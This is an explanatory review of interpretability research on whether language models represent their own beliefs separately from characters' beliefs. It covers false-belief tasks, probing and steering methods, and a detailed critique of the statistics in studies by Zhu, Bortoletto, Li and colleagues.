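# Separate internal representations of a language model's own beliefs and of other agents' beliefs

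## What is the difference between holding a belief and attributing one?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing by people who disagree, make mistakes, lie and invent characters who do the same. Predicting such writing well requires some way of tracking who believes what. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these programs, have therefore asked whether a model represents what other people believe, and whether it also represents what it believes itself. A tool meant to detect when a model asserts something it believes is false needs to find the model's own belief. If the tool picks up a character's or a user's belief instead, it will give the wrong result.

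To hold a belief is to take something to be true. To attribute a belief is to think that someone else holds it, whether or not one agrees. In a simple example, Sally leaves a piece of chocolate in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A competent reader of this story believes that the chocolate is in the box, but attributes to Sally the belief that it is in the basket, and so expects her to look there when she comes back. The reader has to keep both locations in mind at once.

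Psychologists call a story like this and the question about its character a false-belief task. In research on language models, Sally's view is the *protagonist belief*, and the view of a reader who knows everything in the story is the *oracle belief*.

### The origins of the false-belief task

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to reason about the mental states of others. The false belief task grew out of the argument that followed. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts the reply that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators made. An animal that knows there is food in a basket, and sees a second animal searching for food, can predict that the second animal will go to the basket without any idea of what it thinks, because the food really is there. Predictions based on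 the first animal's own knowledge differ from predictions based on the second animal's belief only when the second animal is wrong about where the food is.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into an experiment for children in 1983. Their abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, describes two sketches in which a character puts an object in one place and someone moves it while the character is away. When asked where the character would look, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, but 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains little of this, because the four- to six-year-olds had lost track of where the object started in only about a fifth of their errors. Wimmer and Perner held that to understand another person's wrong belief, a child must represent it as wrong in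 relation to the child's own knowledge. On that account, the task requires a child to hold one belief while attributing another.

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 so they could give it to children with autism. Their version, with Sally and Anne, became the standard one.

### Why correct answers are not enough

Even children's scores on this task are hard to interpret. Bloom and German pointed out that a child can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with other minds. Three-year-olds also fail a "false photograph" task, in which nobody has a false belief. An experimenter photographs a scene, changes it, and asks what the photograph shows. They thought success was more informative than failure, and wrote that it would be big news if a chimpanzee passed.

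That inference is much weaker for a machine. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare the false-belief task with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its head. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition in robots or in animals. They conclude that people who disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind are often asking different questions. Some want to know whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others want to know whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation.

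Psychologists who study infants have a similar disagreement. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, accept the growing evidence that infants are sensitive to false beliefs years before they pass the standard task. They attribute this sensitivity to implicit knowledge of regularities in what people do, without any explicit consideration of the other person's perspective. A language model, which learns from regularities in text, could plausibly develop some sensitivity to false beliefs in a similar way.

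Language models' results on the task support the worry. A well-known study by Michal Kosinski found that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes that remove the false belief. In one story, someone finds a closed bag that is labeled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and Ullman made the bag transparent. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that the older GPT-3.5 often passed the original version and failed the altered one. They also report that many of the errors went away when other researchers spelled out what a transparent bag implies, which suggests that the model could represent the belief well enough but lacked a fact about bags. Still, trouble with small alterations is a common finding in the literature that *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*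 (2026) reviews.

Newer models do better, but a better score does not show how the model reached its answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes note that "this is a classic example of a false belief test". A model that recognises the test may simply know the usual answer. A cruder shortcut is to copy a word from the text. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked a small model what one character thinks another believes about the colour of a cup. When the text mentioned only one colour, the model was right 94% of the time because it copied that colour. When the text mentioned two, so that copying was not enough, it was right 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between them.

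### Looking inside the model

If a model's answers cannot show how it reached them, we can examine its computation instead. Anyone with the model's files can inspect all of it, but it consists of numbers, and we need a few terms to discuss them.

A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, each of which revises them using the surrounding text. For instance, an early layer might encode that "basket" is a container, and a later one that this basket is where Sally left the chocolate.

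An *activation* is the vector the model computes at a given layer and word position, such as the few thousand numbers at the word "basket" after the tenth layer.

The *residual stream* is the running vector at each word position, to which every layer adds its output. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

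*Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that move information from earlier word positions to later ones. When a model completes "Sally will look in the", a head at the last word can move information there from the earlier position of "basket".

Three tools do most of the work in the experiments on belief. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand stories, label each story by whether Sally saw the chocolate move, and fit the probe to predict the label. In symbols, the probe computes

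p = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w pick out a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of activations along which the property is thought to vary. If the probe does well on stories that played no part in fitting it, the information was present in the activations in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

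*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. An activation x becomes x + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength. One could add the "Sally saw it" direction while the model reads the original story and check whether its answer changes from the basket to the box.

*Patching* means replacing activations from one run of a model with those from another. Steele and colleagues gave a model the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" and, as it answered, replaced one part of its activations with activations from a run in which the colour was red. The answer changed to red, which is evidence that the replaced part encoded the colour.

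### Information that is present and information that is used

Of these tools, probes take the least effort to use, and their results are the easiest to over-interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued much of what is present in activations, and it urges caution about what presence implies. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains a check for this, in which researchers give the probe a control task with random labels. A probe that does equally well on the control task has learned about words, not about the property. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that information can be *decoded*, not that the model *uses* it to produce its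 answer. In an early demonstration, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance from models whose task was unrelated to it.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small models, of two layers with one attention head each, to complete strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. A probe could decode how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 between its estimates and the true depth. When the researchers deleted the direction that carried this information, the models still performed as well as before on the harder versions of the task. But when they blocked the attention head from looking back at the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by about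 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point when they blocked a randomly chosen position. Further tests suggested that the depth information helps direct the attention head. The deletion therefore shows only that the models can do without that direction, and they may still use it when it is present.

Activations can also affect a model's output even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects, where patching some middle-layer activations that probes decoded poorly changed the count. The study also found that final-layer activations had no further effect, although a probe could read the count from them accurately.

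Truth probes, which are linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones, may also be a poor guide to what a model acts on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke one such probe into its component features and switched off groups of them. Switching off features chosen partly for how they activate on text changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the features that best matched the probe's direction.

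Steele and colleagues gave a model a text saying that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. A probe on the activation at a colour word identified without error whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But the part of that activation that controlled the model's answer did not distinguish the two, and swapping it shifted answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. A researcher who used only the probe would have looked for the separation between belief and reality in the wrong place. Interventions can also mislead, because a flexible enough search can find a part of the activation that the model does not ordinarily rely on, but that changes the answer when replaced. The best-supported claims use both probes and interventions, with controls for each.

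### Five things that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher has found a direction that the model uses and that separates "true" from "false". The researcher still needs to find out whose beliefs determine what counts as true. For example, a user asks a chatbot for help with a story in which the Eiffel Tower has always stood in Rome, until thieves move it to Madrid while a character called Marta is asleep. The user also mentions, sincerely, that the real tower is in Lyon. The researcher then has to distinguish five questions about the tower's location.

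| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is true in the world? | Paris |
| What is true in the story? | Madrid |
| What does the character, Marta, believe? | Rome |
| What does the current speaker, the user, believe? | Lyon |
| What does the model itself hold? | Presumably Paris, but nothing in the text settles it |

The current speaker is whoever's words the model is reading or producing. When the model replies, the speaker is a *persona*, a character that the model speaks as, such as the default assistant. A model writing as a medieval physician may assert that bloodletting cures fevers, and this assertion expresses the physician's view.

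In most ordinary text the five answers coincide. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is true, its author believes it, and a well-trained model presumably treats it as true as well. This is a serious problem for probing. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, points out that anyone using a probe has to choose in advance which property to look for. If the labels for "true in the world" and "believed by the speaker" agree on every example, a probe trained for one property is equally a probe for the other. Only cases in which the answers differ can show which of them a direction tracks, as Dennett argued about chimpanzees. Sally's story separates what she believes from what is true in the story, but it doesn't separate what is true in the story from what the model itself believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) nevertheless treated the all-knowing reader's view as the model's own in an influential probing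 experiment.

A model also may not divide the cases as the table does. A companion paper by Steele, Wen and Han, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports that an intervention fitted to control a model's answers about a belief also controls, well above chance, its answers about fictions, past states and hypothetical situations. The model may therefore use much of the same mechanism to represent what is true in a story and what a character believes.

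"Belief" has an operational meaning here. A model represents Sally's belief if its activations carry information about what Sally takes to be true, and if altering this information changes its answers about her in the expected way. The model's *own belief* would be whatever it treats as true no matter who is speaking or being described, though whether models have such beliefs is an open question. Neither definition implies that a model is conscious or believes things as a person does. Steele and colleagues use the word in the same limited way and take no position on the criteria, such as accuracy and coherence, that philosophers have proposed for calling an internal state a belief.

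Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has long-running disputes over cases such as Newcomb's problem. A language model can state every side of these disputes, whether or not it holds one of those positions itself.

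## Can a reader's belief and a character's belief be decoded from the same activations?

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) opened this line of research with *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, which tested whether linear probes can recover both a reader's belief and a character's belief from a language model's activations. They studied Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, two small chat models with about seven billion parameters each and publicly available weights.

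### Four cases from one story

The stories came from BigToM, a dataset that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) presented in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. They built it from a template with a slot for each part of a false-belief story. A character wants something, perceives something and forms a belief, and then an event changes the world. The final slot states whether the character perceives the event. GPT-4 filled the template 200 times, writing one sentence for each slot. Gandhi and colleagues combined each set of sentences in 25 ways, which gave 5,000 test items. This method lets a researcher change one sentence of a story and leave the rest alone.

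In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two endings, one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which she does not.

Zhu and colleagues followed each version with one of two statements, either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. Each combination has a *protagonist label*, which records whether the statement is true according to Noor, and an *oracle label*, which records whether it is true according to a reader who knows the whole story.

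| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | True | True |
| Yes | Oat milk | False | False |
| No | Almond milk | False | True |
| No | Oat milk | True | False |

The oracle and protagonist labels agree when Noor sees the swap and are opposite when she misses it. Across all four cases, the two labels are therefore independent, so a probe that has learned only the oracle label will do no better than chance on the protagonist label.

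### Fitting the probes

The models read only the story and the statement, with no question and no instruction to think about anyone's beliefs. At the last token, Zhu and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head. Mistral has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. For each head they fitted one probe to the oracle label and another to the protagonist label. Each probe takes the head's activation x and estimates the probability p that the statement is true from the chosen point of view. The fitting procedure picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the cross-entropy over N examples,

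L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the label is "true" and 0 if it is "false". This quantity grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong.

They also fitted a third probe, which has to identify the row of the table that an example belongs to. It has a separate set of weights for each of the four rows, and computes the probability of row k as

p_k = exp(w_k · x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · x + b_j).

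The row with the highest score gets the highest probability, and the four probabilities add up to 1.

The probes could decode the oracle label almost everywhere except in the earliest layers. In Mistral, the probe on the best head predicted it with 97.8% accuracy, averaged over 100 random splits of the stories into training and validation sets. Most heads predicted the protagonist label no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% validation accuracy. The four-way probe averaged 79.0% on its best head, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes on DeepSeek's heads also predicted the oracle label more accurately than the protagonist label.

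### Why the character's belief is the better test

A head can encode the oracle label without doing anything like reasoning about minds. The swap happens in both versions of Noor's story, so the statement about almond milk is always true and the one about oat milk is always false. A head that compares the statement with the latest contents of the pitcher will encode the correct label.

Many BigToM stories allow an even simpler shortcut because their events damage something: a monkey eats a farmer's ripe mangoes, a wave harms a healthy coral formation, or a cat crushes a chef's tomatoes. The true statement is the one that describes the damage, so a probe could score well on these stories by detecting whether a statement describes something bad.

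The protagonist label is harder because it depends on two facts together. The variable s is +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she does not, and o is +1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false. The protagonist label is s × o, where +1 means "true".

Suppose that a head carries these two facts separately, so that the probe can only add them up with some weights. The probe computes a·s + b·o + c and answers "true" when the result is positive. To get the two "true" rows of the table right, it needs

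a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0.

Adding these together shows that c must be positive. To get the two "false" rows right, it needs

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0,

and adding these shows that c must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy all four conditions. Three rows are possible, for example if the probe answers "true" only when Noor sees the swap and the statement is about almond milk. This rule fails only on the last row of the table.

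With equal numbers of examples in each row, a probe on such a head can therefore reach at most 75%. If a probe reliably does better, the head's activation must already combine what Noor saw with what the statement claims. Working out what she believes requires this combination, so a modest score on the protagonist label is more informative than a nearly perfect score on the oracle label.

However, the margin above 75% is small. The figure of over 80% is for the best of 1,024 heads, and among that many, some will score well by chance. Over the 100 random divisions, the best head's average fell to 78.3%. Zhu and colleagues tested their top ten heads against 75%, which they describe only as "a specific baseline", and reported that all ten passed.

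The test was more lenient than it looks. It corrected for ten comparisons, although the ten heads were the highest-scoring of 1,024. Correcting for all 1,024 would multiply the reported p-values by about a hundred, and four of the ten heads would then miss the usual 5% threshold. The test also treated 100 overlapping divisions of the same stories as independent evidence, which makes the averages look more certain than they are. However, all ten heads are in the same layer. Chance results would more likely be spread across the model, although heads in one layer share the same input, so their chance results can be correlated.

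Neither of the study's other two probes settles whether the model combines the two facts into a belief. The four-way probe can exceed 75% even if a head carries the facts separately, because a weighted sum of them is enough to pick out each row. Its 79.0% accuracy therefore shows that both facts are present in one head, but not that the head has combined them. Zhu and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, which can fit curved boundaries, and found higher accuracy overall. But such a probe can combine the facts itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has done so. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues have since probed models of several sizes, using control tasks to rule out such confounds, in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*.

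### Steering the heads

To test whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues then altered activations while the models answered questions about 100 other stories. In BigToM's *Forward Belief* task, the model reads whether the character perceived the event and then chooses between two options for what the character believes.

Steering changes what a layer adds to the residual stream. For layer l, with a sum over its heads h, the altered computation is

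x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h (Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h).

The matrix P_h maps the residual stream x_l into the smaller space where the head works. Att_h brings in information from other word positions, and Q_h maps the result back so that the layer can add it to the stream. The ordinary model does all of this too, but the last term, α σ_h θ_h, is the intervention. Here θ_h is a direction taken from a probe, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. Zhu and colleagues added this term only to the heads with the most accurate probes. They chose α and the number of heads, which was 16 in Mistral, by trying a range of values.

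They compared four directions. One was a random control. Another pushed the activations towards "true for the protagonist", and a third pushed them away from "true for the oracle". The fourth, from the four-way probe, pushed them towards the case in the last row of the table, where the statement is true for the protagonist and false for the oracle.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Forward Belief. "Both" is the percentage of stories in which a model answered correctly both when the character saw the event and when the character didn't. Gandhi and colleagues count a success on the false-belief version only if the model also passes the true-belief version. Otherwise a model that missed the swap would get credit for answering that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

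| Model and direction | Character saw the event | Character missed it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, towards protagonist | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, protagonist true and oracle false | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
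| DeepSeek, towards protagonist | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| DeepSeek, away from oracle | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| DeepSeek, protagonist true and oracle false | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Disturbing the heads along random directions made little difference, so the large effects depend on the direction used. The direction from the four-way probe raised Mistral's score on false beliefs from 33% to 66%, with almost no effect on its results on unrelated tests of knowledge and grammar.

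Steering along the protagonist probe's direction, in contrast, did almost nothing in Mistral and little in DeepSeek. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger oracle signal may have overpowered it. The models may also not use that direction when they answer. In either case, the strongest evidence from probing comes from the protagonist probe, the only one that has to beat the 75% limit. The strongest evidence from steering comes from the direction of the four-way probe, which can succeed without any combined representation of what the character believes.

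If a head carries the two facts separately, the direction for the last row of the table combines "the character did not see it" and "the statement is false in the story". Steering with this direction could make the model treat every character as having missed the event. Accuracy should then rise when the character missed the event and fall when the character saw it. Both models showed this pattern, and both lost ten points of accuracy on true beliefs.

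Mistral's losses fit this explanation fairly well. Ten of its true-belief answers went from right to wrong. In six, the steered model described the situation before the event, even though the character had seen it change. For instance, it answered that a farmer who had watched the monkey eat his mangoes still believed the branch was full of them. Three other answers began with the correct letter but were marked wrong because of their format, and the last consisted only of a wrong letter.

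### Better reasoning or a shifted bias?

The "both" column helps to separate improved reasoning from a general push towards one kind of answer. A model that ignores what the character saw will give the same belief in both versions of a story, and will be right in exactly one. The number of stories with exactly one right answer is

(right when the character saw) + (right when the character missed it) − 2 × (right in both).

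For Mistral this number fell from 66 to 35 out of 100. After steering, Mistral's answers depended more on whether the character had seen the event, as they should if the model had improved at the task. For DeepSeek the number rose from 46 to 61.

Even Mistral's gain partly reflects answer format. Steering corrected 33 of its false-belief answers, but in 13 of these the unsteered model had already described the right belief after giving the wrong letter. In one story, a fisherman called Kofi sees clear skies and does not notice an approaching storm. Unsteered, Mistral picked the letter for "there is a storm approaching" but then wrote that Kofi wrongly believes the weather is perfect for sailing. With steering, it picked the letter that matched Kofi's belief.

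Answer options can also distort results in newer models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that removing the options from another set of belief stories sharply raised the scores of models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1.

In the remaining 20 stories, Mistral changed its wording as well as its answer letter. The 33 corrected answers were split almost evenly between the two letters, so a preference for one letter cannot explain them. But Mistral may already have distinguished characters who saw the event from characters who missed it, while favouring the true state of the world so strongly that the distinction rarely showed in its answers. Steering by a constant amount against that bias would then reveal the distinction without giving the model any new ability to track beliefs.

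DeepSeek's false-belief score rose almost as much, from 47% to 74%, but its score on both versions barely moved, from 37% to 38%. The individual answers suggest that steering shifted the model's bias. Across the two versions, 59 answers switched between right and wrong. In 56 of these cases the model moved from the second option to the first, and in 48 it moved towards what the character had believed before the event. Every switch fits at least one of these tendencies, so all 59 can be explained without assuming that the model became better at using what the character saw.

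DeepSeek's accuracy, averaged over the two versions, rose from 60% to about 69%, and the number of stories it got wrong in both versions fell from 17 to 1. A preference for one letter could have produced many of those double errors. Whenever both versions of a story appear in Zhu and colleagues' published lists of changed answers, the correct letter is the same in each. A model that tends to answer (b) will therefore tend to fail both versions when the answer is (a), and pushing it towards (a) will correct some of those errors without improving its reasoning. There may also be a small real improvement, but these results give little reason to think so.

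### Transfer to other tasks

If the four-way direction is related to belief in general, it should also work on tasks that involve belief in other ways. BigToM includes two such tasks. In *Forward Action*, the model has to predict what the character will do next, which depends on what she believes. In *Backward Belief*, the story describes the character's next action instead of saying whether she saw the event, and the model has to infer her belief from that action. For example, if a pearl diver swims down to collect an oyster that an octopus has already opened and left empty, she presumably still expects to find a pearl. This inference is hard for people too. Gandhi and colleagues found that human participants were right 82% of the time when the character's belief was true and 72% of the time when it was false.

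Zhu and colleagues applied the directions they had found with Forward Belief to both tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Task and model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Action, Mistral | 92 → 90 | 30 → 40 | 26 → 33 |
| Forward Action, DeepSeek | 77 → 75 | 48 → 57 | 31 → 37 |
| Backward Belief, Mistral | 91 → 73 | 22 → 38 | 16 → 22 |
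| Backward Belief, DeepSeek | 64 → 57 | 50 → 57 | 29 → 28 |

On Forward Action, both models improved on false beliefs and lost little on true ones. In Mistral, the direction fitted to another task worked about as well as one fitted to Forward Action, which raised the false-belief score to 41% and the score on both versions to 31%. On Backward Belief, Mistral gained 16 points on false beliefs but lost 18 on true ones, and DeepSeek gained 7 and lost 7. Steering DeepSeek in a random direction gave a slightly higher score on both versions (32%) than steering it in the direction from the other task.

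The directions also transferred, more weakly, to ToMi, an older set of stories written as short sentences in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects. In one, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. With the direction from BigToM, Mistral's accuracy on the false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0% (compared with 63.3% for a random direction), but its accuracy across all questions rose by only about two points.

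Probing gave similar results. Probes on most of DeepSeek's attention heads predicted the oracle label on ToMi, and probes on a few heads in the middle layers also distinguished the protagonist's belief. In BigToM's stories of damage, a probe could predict the oracle label by detecting bad news, but this cannot explain the oracle result on ToMi, because moving a belt is neither good nor bad news. Across heads, probe accuracies on the two sets of stories had a correlation of 0.86, although the probes' directions were only moderately similar.

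Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly each word of a story affects the activations along these directions. The most influential words described the character's desire and first action, the event, and whether the character perceived it. A reader needs most of this information to work out what the character believes, but we would also expect this result if the heads carried the separate pieces of information and had not yet combined them into a belief.

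### From stories to videos

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) extended the method to models that take in video as well as text. It introduced GridToM, a dataset of 1,296 short animations in which two coloured triangles move around a grid with three rooms. In a typical example, the yellow triangle watches the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. Yellow sees this move if it has left its door open, but if it has closed the door, it still believes that white is in the red room.

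Someone who knows how false-belief tests usually go can easily overlook the door. Given both video and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered every question correctly when the door was closed, but only 6.2% when it was open, because it nearly always answered as if yellow had missed the move. Human participants scored 99.9% in both conditions. GPT-4o would therefore have scored slightly higher than people on a test that included only false beliefs.

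Li and colleagues then probed the attention heads of two smaller models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Probes on many heads, from the middle layers to the last, predicted the protagonist label accurately, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found only a small group of such heads. Li and colleagues suggest that beliefs are easier to carry through to the final layers because the grid world is simple.

How the examples were built could also explain the result. For the closed-door stories, examples labelled "true" came with a video of what the yellow triangle could see, and examples labelled "false" came with a video of everything. A probe could tell these apart by detecting which video the model had received, without any information about beliefs. The 75% limit does not apply either, because the label no longer depends only on what the character saw and what the statement claims. A probe can't use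 this shortcut in Noor's story, because the model reads the same text before both statements.

Steering towards the protagonist label improved the scores of both video models, although the same kind of direction had done little in Mistral and DeepSeek. With video and text together, LLaVA-Next-Video's score rose from 53.2% to 63.8% with the door open and from 42.8% to 51.6% with it closed. The unsteered model had almost always named the same room whether or not the door was open, so it got only 0.8% of stories right in both conditions. Steering raised this to 22.0%, which is still below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for every answer.

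At least one of the three figures reported for Qwen2-VL is wrong. Li and colleagues report that the steered model was right on 60.4% of stories with the door open, 97.4% with it closed, and 31.2% in both conditions. But if it failed only 2.6% of the stories with the door closed, it must have been right in both conditions on at least 57.8%. The size of the improvement in that model is therefore unclear.

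## Do the results hold across models, prompts and control tests?

Zhu and colleagues probed two chat models of about the same size, using one prompt wording. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto and colleagues extended the experiment to twelve models and several wordings, and added checks on the probes. They could decode the oracle label from every model. The protagonist label was easier to decode in larger and fine-tuned models, and small changes to the prompt often lowered accuracy.

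### Twelve models

A *base* model is trained only to predict text, while a *fine-tuned* model is trained further, for example on sample answers to questions or on people's ratings of its answers. Bortoletto and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The other six models were from the Pythia family and included five base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Pythia's training text is public and does not include BigToM. Llama-2 came out after BigToM, so it may have been trained on it.

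The probes were fitted to the residual stream after each layer rather than to individual attention heads. The largest model has 80 layers, so the best layer is less likely to score well by chance than the best of 1,024 heads.

Probes for the oracle label approached 100% accuracy within the first layers, and reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia model. Probes for the protagonist label did badly in early layers and improved in the middle ones. They reached around 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which is nearly as large. Bortoletto and colleagues think this is probably because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

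Fine-tuning helped most in small models. At each model's best layer, the chat version of Llama-2 beat the base version by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion. Bortoletto and colleagues also report a gain of "up to" 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, which may come from comparing a single layer. The base version of Llama-2-7B peaked between 60% and 70%, and the chat version peaked above 80%. If the four cases are equally common in the data, a probe that adds up separate facts can reach at most 75%. Of these two versions, only the chat version exceeds that limit. None of the Pythia base models exceeds it.

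The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the finding that belief representations improve with model size and instruction tuning, but the evidence comes from two model families. Fine-tuning may change when a model works out a belief, rather than whether it can. A chat model that reads a story followed by a statement may treat this as a request to judge the statement, while a base model continues the text. Steele and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in models' answers, since fine-tuning and adding worked examples to the prompt both sharply changed the scores.

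### What a control task rules out

A probe on a large model has thousands of weights and, in BigToM, only 200 stories to learn from. It can easily fit labels that have nothing to do with beliefs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure this. They probed a language model called ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might always have label 17. The probe's *selectivity* is

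selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe of ELMo scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it could do nearly as well by memorising. Control scores also depend on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that they fell substantially when the model had random weights.

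As a different control, Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the protagonist labels among the examples and fitted new probes, which scored at chance. They took this as evidence that the original probes had found real structure. But shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a probe that had memorised every training example would score at chance on new ones. The result rules out some errors, such as testing a probe on its own training examples, but doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

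In their other, more informative check, they reduced each activation to its top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. Probes generally kept most of their accuracy, even though having far fewer inputs left them much less able to memorise. The first version of the work, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), already included this check. The check cannot rule out a shortcut that is itself prominent in the activations.

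### Why some probes did worse than chance

In early layers, probes for the protagonist label scored well below 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but a probe that has learned only irrelevant details should score about 50%. They add that Zhu and colleagues' code replaces every accuracy below 50% with 50%, which would have hidden any such scores.

One possible explanation is that versions of the same story ended up in both the training and the test data. Suppose an early layer carries what Noor saw and what the statement claims as separate facts, and the probe has learned three versions of her story:

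| Version | Correct label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the swap, almond milk | True | +1 |
| Sees the swap, oat milk | False | −1 |
| Misses the swap, almond milk | False | −1 |

Because the probe adds up its inputs, these three scores determine the score for the remaining version, in which Noor misses the swap and the statement is about oat milk. That score is (−1) + (−1) − (+1) = −3, so the probe outputs "false" when the correct label is "true". The better the probe fits the first three versions, the more reliably it misclassifies the last one. This would also explain why probes on Llama-2-7B-chat scored at chance when Bortoletto and colleagues cut the probes' training to fewer than ten steps.

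The same overlap would inflate the oracle scores. The statement about almond milk is true whether or not Noor sees the swap, so a probe that has learned the answer for one version can reuse it for the other. A probe on a tiny model could then reach 95% even if the model doesn't track the story. This is only a possibility, because Bortoletto and colleagues don't specify how they divided the versions. Their shuffled-label test could not detect the problem, because they ran it only on the protagonist labels and because shuffling gives the two versions unrelated labels. A control in Hewitt and Liang's style, which gives each statement a fixed arbitrary label, could detect it.

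### Sensitivity to wording

Bortoletto and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt. They expected the first two in the table to lower accuracy and the other two to raise it.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on protagonist accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| A second statement, taken from another story | Lower in every model |
| "In the end" before the statement | Generally lower |
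| A sentence giving Noor's initial belief, before the swap | Higher |

Accuracy on the oracle label stayed high throughout, though it fell to about 95% with the second statement. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent the all-knowing view robustly, but their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle.

Some of these changes test this better than others. In the published example of the second change, the irrelevant statement ("The water valve is closed") comes last, and the probe reads the activation at the last token. A lower score may therefore mean only that the model has stopped processing the statement about Noor. Adding her initial belief makes the task easier, because the false-belief version of the story then states the answer outright.

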